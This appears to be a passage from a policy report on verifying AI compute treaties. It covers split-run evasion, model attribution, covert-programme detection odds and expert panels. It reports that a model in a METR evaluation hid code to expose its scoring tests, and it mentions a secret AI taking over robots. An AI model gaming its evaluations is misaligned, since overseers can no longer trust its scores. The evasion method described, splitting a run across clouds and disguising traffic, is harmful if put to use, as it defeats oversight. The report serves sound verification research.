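Under the earlier assumptions, each part uses 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the limit, but together they use 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if dividing the run wastes a quarter of the work, the result equals a single-site run of 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the limit. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the developer pays $4.5 million.

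Each provider sees a small customer who pays on time. Its identity check confirms that the renting company exists and shows who owns it on paper. A classifier may show that the chips are being used for training, but a run of that size is permitted. Network records may not reveal the other two sites either, because the developer can exchange updates through a commercial storage service, as Covenant-72B's participants did. Each cloud then appears to be uploading files to a well-known company.

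The US rule might not catch the run. Even if officials treated the three sites as linked, their 750 chips would total 11.88 million units, just below the threshold. This part of the rule wouldn't apply at all to an American developer that divided a run in the same way.

To detect a training run split across several sites, verifiers would have to combine records from different companies and countries. Kryś and colleagues think that the volume of data a site sends and receives, and the internet addresses it communicates with, might reveal such a run, but they expect this to be difficult unless cloud providers share information. Rentals of similar size and date aren't enough to show that jobs belong to the same run. If 1,000 customers each rent about 250 chips in the same quarter, there are about 166 million possible groups of three. It would be better evidence if the jobs in a group all paused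 to exchange updates at the same moments, used the same storage account or were paid for from the same source. The storage company could see all the uploads without knowing what they were for, and a bank might see all the payments.

The MIRI draft would make the developer's task harder because it requires approval and monitoring even for runs of this size. Each of the three companies would have to declare its run, and inspectors who repeated parts of it would find that the weights jumped after every exchange in a way that the declared data and code did not explain. Recomputation can expose a divided run even if inspectors do not suspect that the companies are connected. A treaty with a cap but no monitoring below it would not provide for this check.

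If the verifiers connect the three jobs and trace the money to the holding company, they have shown that somebody broke the limit. To identify the developer, they still need its employees' logins, its code, a cooperative intermediary or the finished model.

### What a released model gives away

A model's behaviour can offer clues to its origin. If it refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, its developer probably had to satisfy Chinese censors. But another developer could add or remove such refusals with brief further training. A model's claims about its own identity are even less reliable. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, possibly because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers.

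A model's components can also mislead investigators about who developed it. Covenant AI developed Covenant-72B, but the model splits text into tokens with software from Google's Gemma 3 and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3. These similarities show only which public tools the developer used.

If the developer publishes the weights, investigators can compare them with those of other models. Weights usually change little when someone adapts an existing model, so a close match suggests that the new model was built from the old one. This could show that a supposedly independent model began with a particular company's files, but not whether the company supplied them or someone copied them. A model trained from scratch would have no earlier model to match. The most direct evidence would be a copy of the released weights saved on a cloud provider's disk before the release. A developer that wanted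 to hide the run could prevent these comparisons by keeping the model private.

### When a state answers for a company

Even proving who the developer was doesn't automatically make its government responsible. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own agencies and of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for private conduct that it later adopts as its own.

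Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of humanitarian law, because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a government could subsidise a developer, sell it cheap electricity and welcome its results without being responsible for a particular training run.

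A state can also be at fault for what it knowingly tolerates. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The judges said that control of territory doesn't by itself prove knowledge, but they allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence because Albania's control had kept Britain from obtaining direct proof. Registered chips and large electricity bills could serve as similar evidence against a state that denied knowing about a training run on its soil. The evidence would be much weaker against Malaysia or Brazil in the example, because each provider had an apparently lawful customer.

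Negotiators can avoid part of this problem by writing responsibility into the treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and supervise. Under a similar clause on training, China would be responsible for the developer in the example wherever it had rented its chips, whether or not Chinese officials knew. Malaysia and Brazil would be responsible for how well they supervised the cloud providers. The treaty would still have to define which companies count as national and, as with the US headquarters test, the outcome would depend heavily on that definition.

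Without such a clause, a government can deny involvement by saying that the company acted alone, that a foreign provider concealed the work, or that its own investigation is still under way. If that investigation outlasts the response window, a guilty government benefits as much as if it had been cleared. Other states also can't easily tell whether a government is lying or has deliberately avoided finding out. A duty to collect customer records would make deliberate ignorance itself a violation.

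The parties could also set a deadline for handing over those records and treat a refusal as a breach, much as the US rule treats a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a sign of forbidden use. This would take away a guilty government's easiest excuse, but it would also penalise an innocent government that kept poor records or refused because the same servers held military work.

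## Estimates of whether a secret programme would be found

There has never been an international agreement on training compute, so there is no record of how many secret AI programmes inspectors find and how many they miss. Published estimates of the chance of discovery therefore rely on scenarios and personal judgement. They are only as reliable as their assumptions, but they show which assumptions affect the result most.

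The most detailed scenario is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The forecasters expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about 2030 if nobody intervenes. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to slow down, hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s and put off superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A* works only if no secret programme overtakes the legal ones during that decade.

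### How many chips could go missing

Under Plan A, the two countries take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan but is not a listed author, reports that the forecasters expect 98.5% of existing chips to be found.

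The forecasters' supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quoted this range in the comments on *Suggestions for further work*, the AI Futures Project's list of open questions. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of the total. The 98.5% figure therefore seems to describe the pessimistic end of the estimate rather than its middle.

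The estimate assumes that the American government is competent at tracking chips and the Chinese government at hiding them. Recent tracking has been worse than that. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about 3% of the world's stock at the time, more than twice the top of the forecasters' range, and about a third of China's total computing capacity. Tracking should improve under an agreement, because smugglers did not face a joint inventory or inspectors in chip factories. But a state that began hiding chips five years before a deal, rather than one year, might well exceed the range.

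Kokotajlo argues that most chips are hard to hide. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimates that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that states could declare. The other 1% of the 2029 stock would still be two million H100-equivalents.

A state could also cheat without hiding chips. When the AI Futures Project presented the plan on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that, according to the plan itself, a state could conceal forbidden research inside permitted work at a monitored site. The forecasters give no estimate of how much research could get through this way.

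### Why a hidden programme would be slow

In one branch of the scenario, a Chinese programme beneath a hydroelectric dam has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. It would need about 400 MW if it used as much power per unit of computing as the Abilene data centre in Texas. The programme still progresses slowly, because the forecasters assume that AI research depends heavily on computing power for experiments. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

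They also expect a covert programme to have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal. If the same rule holds beyond a tenfold cut, the slowdown is

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14.

The table shows how long a covert programme would need to match one year of a leading developer's work.

| Compute compared with a leading developer | Best guess | Fast end of the interval | Slow end |
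|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 6 years | 3.5 years | 8 years |
| One-thirtieth | 14 years | 6 years | 22 years |
| One-hundredth | 36 years | 12 years | 64 years |

One reader was baffled that a programme about a year away from superintelligence in 2030 would need until about 2044 to reach it. The middle row shows why. It also shows that the result is fragile, because at the fast end of the forecasters' own interval the programme would reach superintelligence in 2036, well before the plan ends. The forecasters attribute most of their uncertainty to not knowing how quickly AI software is improving today.

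The covert programme is slow because it first has to discover what to train, not because the final training run takes so long. In the same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional company uses 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to produce a superhuman system, according to another reader. On the assumptions used earlier, that much computing would take 500,000 H100s a little over six years, and 1.5 million about two. A state that stole the method, or read it in a published paper, could skip much of the discovery work.

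### What the published odds mean

In the discussion under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter speaking for the modellers estimated a roughly 10% chance that a covert programme would match top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. The commenter also estimated a roughly 50% chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade by then.

The first number is the chance that a programme both stays hidden and succeeds, so it does not imply a 90% chance of discovery. If an undisturbed programme had a 20% chance of succeeding by 2040, a 10% chance of undetected success would mean that half of such programmes stay hidden. If an undisturbed programme had a 50% chance, only a fifth would. The slower the forecasters think a covert programme would be, the lower the chance of discovery implied by their 10%.

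The forecasters are less specific about discovery alone. One was very confident that no covert programme would exist by 2040 in the scenario, because new technology, such as lie detectors, would let officials prove they were not cheating. Even without that technology, the forecaster thought inspectors would very likely detect a programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but was less sure of this. The same forecaster, or a colleague, puts the chance of such detectors at about two-thirds once AI reaches the level of top experts. *Suggestions for further work* says that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

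Another participant on LessWrong put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert programme with 100,000 chips at more than 70%, but offered no calculation. The estimate assumes a different plan, in which governments destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Under this plan, a covert programme could not replace its chips, and the participant thought most would break after about five years. If half failed every five years, 25,000 would be left after ten.

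The participant was replying to a warning from one of the forecasters that a small hidden stock of chips could matter more if everyone else had destroyed theirs. Under *Plan A*, a secret programme with 100,000 chips competes against an enormous legal industry. Without that industry, the same programme might have no competition, and ten years of research could bring it close to automating its own work.

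### Whether either side would cheat

The participant who gave the 70% figure also doubted that the United States or China would try to run a secret programme. Governments willing to blow up their own chip factories would be afraid of AI, and a secret programme would expose them to the same danger as everyone else. They would also expect a rival that had made the same sacrifice to bomb any programme it found.

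Another participant objected that fear would lead the two countries to agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain power by going slightly over it while the other complied. The sceptic replied that countries sometimes keep promises even when they would benefit from breaking them.

The objection is right if danger rises gradually, so that a small secret lead brings a large advantage and little added risk. It fails if leaders believe the next step could kill them too, because a lead is then worth nothing. Leaders would probably disagree about when the next step becomes that dangerous, and a secret programme needs only one government that thinks that point is still some way off. Fear might therefore make attempts rarer, but a verifier can't rely on it instead of detection.

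### Combining several methods

Suppose that satellites, chip records and human sources each have a 30% chance of exposing a programme in any given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% in one year, and 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88% in two.

If all three fail for the same reason, the figure for the year stays at 30%.

The detection methods are only partly independent, because they look for different traces but share some weaknesses. A programme that hides its heat under a dam can still leave a gap in a chip inventory or employ an engineer who reveals it. But a small, disciplined programme that uses old chips in an existing building leaves fewer traces for any method to find. An intelligence service can also plan around all of the methods if it knows what its rival is monitoring.

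AI may weaken several detection methods at once, including satellite analysis and human spying. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but fill it with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a case officer will meet an agent.

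Leaks also become more likely as more people know about a secret, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes in discussing whether companies could conceal rapid AI progress. If each insider has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing a programme in a year, the chance of exposure that year is 63% with 1,000 insiders and about 10% with 100. A programme that used AI for much of its research could manage with fewer people, so leaks may become less likely to expose secret programmes as AI improves.

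A simple model shows what a shared weakness does over time. Assume that 40% of programmes are so well hidden that none of the three methods can find them. For each method to keep its average of 30%, it must have a 50% chance of finding any of the rest. In the first year the three together find

0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) = 52.5% of all programmes.

| Assumption | Found within 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
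| The three methods fail independently | 66% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 40% of programmes are hidden from all three | 53% | 59% | 60% |
| All three fail together, with a new chance each year | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| All three fail together, for a reason that lasts | 30% | 30% | 30% |

After one year, the partly shared weakness lowers the chance of detection by only 13 percentage points compared with full independence. After five years, it lowers it by almost 40, because inspectors have already found nearly everything they are able to find. Extra years of watching therefore help much less than they would under full independence, and a government that has found nothing for five years can't conclude that no secret programme exists. To improve its chance of detecting one, it would need a method with a different weakness.

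### Finding it in time

An agreement needs discovery before the programme succeeds, not merely at some point. If the yearly chance is constant, the chance of finding a programme that needs *T* years to succeed is

1 − (1 − yearly chance)ᵀ.

| Time the programme needs | 10% chance a year | 30% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 77% | 99% |
| 6 years | 47% | 88% |
| 3 years | 27% | 66% |
| 1 year | 10% | 30% |

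Inspectors' success thus depends heavily on how fast the programme works. With a 10% chance of detection each year, they would find about three-quarters of programmes that work at the speed of the forecasters' best guess, but fewer than half of those at the fast end of the forecasters' interval.

Whether inspectors would find a secret programme in time also depends on what the agreement forbids. *Plan A* considers programmes to build AI that rivals top human experts, which may take years. A programme with 500,000 H100s would exceed the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 83 minutes, so inspectors could enforce that limit only by finding the chips before anyone switched them on.

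The yearly chance of detection is unlikely to be constant. A state is most exposed while it diverts chips, builds the site and recruits staff, because a running programme gives outsiders less to notice. But inspectors should get better with time, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that AI could do little to help enforce the deal at the start and much more later. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance a year of finding a programme for the first five years and 30% a year for the next five. They would find 87% of programmes within ten years, but only 23% within the first five. A forecast that a programme would probably be found by 2040 is therefore little guide to whether it would be found by 2033.

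Success might also reveal a programme that nobody had found. The participant with the 70% estimate argued that a state with a secret superior AI would still have to build robots, chip factories or drones to benefit from it, and that others would see this construction. The argument is weaker under *Plan A*, because by then the world would already have vast data centres and many robots, which the secret AI might be able to take over.

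### What better algorithms do for a fixed stock

A hidden programme can become more capable without adding chips if its algorithms improve. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing for the same result, 500,000 chips can do what a million did before. The table shows how many H100-equivalents a programme would need to match its later results using only the algorithms available when the agreement began. The two slowest rates of improvement correspond to tenfold and hundredfold gains over a decade, which one of the forecasters imagined for a covert programme working alone. A threefold gain each year is close to common estimates for language models in the early 2020s.

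| Improvement in algorithms | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold in a decade | 0.8 million | 1.6 million | 5 million |
| 100-fold in a decade | 1.3 million | 5 million | 50 million |
| 3-fold each year | 4.5 million | 120 million | 30 billion |

A programme that starts with a thirtieth of a leading developer's compute makes up the difference after about 15 years at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, seven at the middle rate and three at the fastest. It would probably take longer than this, because many improvements work only in large training runs. One LessWrong user claimed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

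An algorithmic breakthrough would change the estimate most. Another participant assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed assumed here for an H100. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million hidden chips might run more than a million artificial minds. However, estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. One of the forecasters also replied that researchers have long looked for such an algorithm without success. That is a good reason to think a breakthrough unlikely in any one year, but a weaker reason to expect none during a plan that has to last ten years.

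*Plan A* requires developers to publish their research, which would help each side see what the other knows but would also give a covert programme new algorithms. The forecasters accept this and want regulators to hold back new algorithms while legal AI advances mainly through more chips, which a covert programme couldn't get from published research. A sceptic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If algorithmic progress slowed from threefold a year to threefold every two years, a programme with a thirtieth of the compute would make up the difference in about six years.

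Building more legal chips makes a fixed hidden stock less important but creates two other problems. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* points out that the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that all of it could speed up a race if the deal broke down. The growth also makes percentages misleading. According to a participant on LessWrong, the plan at one point aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute. If the 2029 stock grew 100-fold, to 20 billion H100-equivalents, the unverified 0.1% would be 20 million, about 13 times the median estimate of what China could hide at the start. To keep the unverified stock to 1.5 million, inspectors would have to verify 99.9925% of the total.

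## What expert panels can and cannot settle

An inspectorate counting the world's AI chips will probably find inconsistent entries, and someone then has to decide what they mean. Each government could decide for itself, or the parties could refer doubtful cases to a panel of experts. How much a panel can settle depends on what the parties ask it.

Suppose the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is in force, and a developer trains a model on 250 H100s for 100 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run uses 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and is legal, but at 50% it uses 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and breaks the limit. Inspectors can't tell from the chip records whether the run was legal, but the question has a correct answer, and they can get close to it by rerunning samples of the work.

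Explaining an anomaly is harder. If inspectors can't find 290 chips that the register lists at a site, everyone may agree on the count, but the panel still has to judge whether the operator lost track of the chips or hid them. Measurement can rule out some explanations. For example, an operator that blames breakdowns should be able to produce the broken chips. But measurement can't establish intent, and the chip count at Megaspeed left the same question open.

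The parties might also ask whether a model is dangerously capable. A simple cap on FLOP avoids this question at first, but negotiators face it when they decide whether to lower the cap because algorithms have improved, or whether a pause can end. Under an arrangement like MAIM, it may be the only question that matters. Experts disagree about both what to measure and the results.

| Question for the panel | What measurement can supply | What is left to judgement |
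|---|---|---|
| Did a run exceed the limit? | Chip-hours, power readings, repeated samples of the work | Which computing counts towards the run |
| Is an anomaly an error or a violation? | The size of the anomaly, and which innocent explanations fit it | Intent, and how often honest operators make such mistakes |
| Is a system dangerously capable? | Scores on a chosen set of tasks | Whether the tasks resemble the danger, whether the model showed all it can do, and how much risk is acceptable |

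### The 150-kiloton limit

Experts can argue for years even about a number. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the strength of the seismic waves, using a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

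The value of *b* is roughly 0.75. The value of *a* depends on the rock under the test site. The Americans knew it for Nevada, where they had set off the explosions themselves. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is hotter than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan and absorbs more of the waves, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produced a magnitude about 0.35 higher than one of the same size in Nevada. An analyst who ignored this would overestimate the yield by a factor of

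10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9

and mistake a legal test of 150 kilotons for one of about 440.

Analysts made a correction but disagreed about how large it should be. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely" violation, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists outside the government thought the correction was too small. The CIA lowered its yield estimates by about a fifth in 1986, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

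Random error made matters worse, because a seismic estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even with a perfect correction, a country that tested at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to break the limit about half the time. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but this helped little while they could not agree how to measure a breach.

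More argument about the same data would probably not have ended the dispute. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, which gave both sides a common reference. The treaty finally entered into force in 1990 with a new verification protocol. In compute accounting, the counterpart of *a* is the share of peak speed that chips achieve. Both countries could run an agreed set of jobs on Nvidia and Huawei chips and record the results before either accused the other of a violation.

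### The Vela flash

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had detected 41 earlier explosions this way, and other evidence had confirmed every one. This time no state admitted to a test, and suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa.

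The White House asked a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine the signal. They concluded in 1980 that it probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, though they couldn't rule one out. Brightness readings from the satellite's two light sensors had differed in a way that a distant source would not explain. The panel thought a tiny meteoroid might have struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors from close by. American aircraft had also found no radioactive fallout.

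Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories disagreed and thought a nuclear test was more likely. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sound signals that seemed to support this view. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test, but no government has since confirmed one.

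Much of the disagreement was about how to weigh a good record against one odd reading. If all 41 of 41 alarms were genuine, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). A nuclear explosion was therefore the natural first guess, but a strange enough reading could still be a false alarm. People could reasonably disagree, depending on whether they trusted the record or the analysis of the sensors.

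The White House, which sponsored the panel, also had a stake in its verdict. A confirmed Israeli test would have put Carter under pressure to punish an ally, and critics suspected, but never proved, that the White House had wanted a doubtful verdict. Either way, if a panel appointed by one government couldn't convince that government's own agencies, a similar panel would have little chance of convincing a rival.

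### One model, three results

Experts can agree on what a kiloton is, but they have no comparable measure of dangerous capability. An evaluation by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, illustrates the problem. In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

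GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests that would decide its score. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts.

| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; those attempts are discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
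| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. At that pace, the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. If a treaty had banned models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under the other two.

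A model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its skill. But a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a different skill, which may be more worrying. A treaty could choose one rule in advance for scoring such attempts, though it would then measure only what that rule captures.

METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, basing this partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. That is a sensible use of expertise, but another expert could weigh the same material differently. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty panel would need a right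 of access that doesn't depend on the developer's consent.

### Forecasts that differ by decades

Experts disagree more when they make predictions. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, allows for anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration by 2030. That range is probably a fair summary of expert opinion, but it gives negotiators no basis for deciding whether a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will still be low enough in three years.

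In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project expects some milestones within a few years. In April, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company that had an automated coder would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

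These two dates describe different events, which explains part of the gap. But another AI Futures forecast concerns something much closer to the Institute's AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Better definitions would not close a gap of more than twenty years.

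Forecasts can also change faster than a treaty body could meet. In August Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By November all the forecasters expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Their main reason was a single report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

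Changing one's mind when a forecast fails is good practice, but a panel of these people, asked in August, would have given an answer they no longer believed in November. Other well-informed people drew weaker conclusions from the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought that many forecasters were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

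One of these disputes is over whether the growth of time horizons is itself speeding up as AI improves. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report that people disagree strongly about this and that the disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions. In a simple calculation, a horizon that starts at 11.3 hours and doubles every four months reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 30 months. If each doubling after the first takes 20% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 16 months. The first few doublings would look much alike under both assumptions, especially with measurements as uncertain as METR's.

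### One paper and its readers

A panel's report also has to withstand its readers' scrutiny. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines whether AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", compressing years of AI progress into months or less, through a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors.

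Their argument depends heavily on a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. Each time the total effort put into research doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times. If the research workforce consists of AI and grows in proportion to that efficiency, a simple model gives

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^((1 − r) ÷ r)

| r | Each doubling of efficiency takes |
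|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last |
| 1 | The same time |
| 1.2 | 11% less |
| 1.9 | 28% less |

Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

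Chan and colleagues also consider other plausible obstacles, namely shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. The available data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. If experiments can stay small, a hidden programme would be more dangerous than *Plan A*'s forecasters think.

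The paper concludes that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. Newspapers emphasized different things. Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) said in its headline that a year of AI progress might be compressed into five weeks, and added that the explosion was closer than people imagined. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) led with the claim that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable within years, but also reported that the explosion had not begun. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* stressed that the evidence was preliminary and mixed and that the paper did not present the outcome as inevitable.

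All three had some basis in the text, but the researchers made the more dramatic readings easier, because the body of the paper calls the evidence mixed while its abstract and GovAI's web summary under the same title do not. The list of signatories doesn't show how far the profession agrees. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* pointed out that Yann LeCun, often named with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, took no part. Governments that receive a panel's finding will have stronger motives than newspapers to choose the sentence that suits them.

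### How much an alarm should change a government's mind

Even a good panel raises false alarms, and these matter most when violations are rare. Suppose that 5% of the cases referred to a panel are violations, and that the panel flags 80% of violations and 10% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are violations, of which it flags 40. The other 950 are innocent, and it flags 95 of them. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged case is a violation:

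(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%

An alarm makes a violation six times as likely as before, but the accused is still probably innocent. A government would be badly mistaken to read "the panel catches 80% of violations" as "there is an 80% chance of a violation".

If a second panel had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first panel's, it would on average flag 32 of the 40 remaining violations and only 9.5 of the 95 innocent cases. A case that both panels flagged would then have a 77% chance of being a violation, up from 30%. If the second panel studied the same data with the same method and therefore always agreed with the first, the chance would stay at 30%, however many experts signed its report.

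Real panels would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second panel shares some data with the first and flags 90% of the violations the first caught, but also half of the innocent cases the first wrongly flagged. If both panels flag a case, the chance of a violation is then 43%. This is why the Naval Research Laboratory's sound recordings were potentially more useful in the Vela dispute than another review of the satellite signal.

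The result also depends on what a government believed beforehand.

| Chance of a violation before any finding | After one alarm | After two alarms with shared data | After two independent alarms | After one alarm and one independent all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% | 39% | 2% |
| 5% | 30% | 43% | 77% | 9% |
| 20% | 67% | 78% | 94% | 31% |
| 50% | 89% | 94% | 98% | 64% |

Two governments can accept the same finding and error rates and still disagree, without either misreading the panel. After an alarm, a government that had trusted its rival would still consider a violation unlikely, while one that had thought cheating as likely as not would be nearly certain of it. Further independent findings, rather than the panel's authority alone, would eventually bring their views closer.

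The table assumes everyone knows the panel's error rates, but measuring them would take many practice cases. If a panel wrongly flags one of 20 innocent test cases, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. If the chance of a violation was 5% before an alarm, it could then be anywhere from 14% to 98% afterward. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 10% to within three percentage points takes almost 400 innocent test cases. The parties could stage some of these at cooperating data centres, with a few secret runs mixed in, but they couldn't reproduce a rival's best deception.

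### What happens without a panel

These weaknesses don't justify having no panel, because governments would then interpret the same anomalies alone. An intelligence agency has reason to warn too often, because it can expect a public inquiry if it misses a violation, while few people hear about most of its false alarms. If an agency flags 90% of violations and 30% of innocent cases, it will catch 45 of the 50 violations in the example, five more than the panel. It will also raise 285 false alarms, compared with the panel's 95, and about 86% of its alarms will be false.

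Each side would also rely on evidence that the other can't see. A suspected government can't correct a mistake in its accuser's classified file, and the accuser can't tell from a denial alone whether it is true. A panel can ask the suspected government specific questions and record whether the answers fit the evidence. In the yield dispute, the two sides eventually addressed the problem by replacing their private assumptions with measurements that both had witnessed.

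A panel can also clear the innocent. In the example, it clears 865 cases, ten of which are violations, so an all-clear reduces the chance of a violation from 5% to about 1.2%. A rival's denial barely reduces that chance, because the rival would deny a violation whether or not it had committed one.

The best objection to deferring to a panel is that a government may know more than the panel does. If a spy has seen a hidden data centre, the government would be wrong to defer to experts who lack that report. It could share its evidence with the panel in confidence, as states do with the IAEA, but it might refuse for fear of exposing the spy. A panel can therefore reduce worst-case readings but not eliminate them.

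### Designing a panel

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions | Keeps the finding close to what experts can measure | Leaves intent and responsibility to governments |
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Prevents either side from choosing a standard to fit the case | They become outdated, and developers can work around them |
| Published dissent | Shows how strong the evidence is | Gives the accused an excuse |
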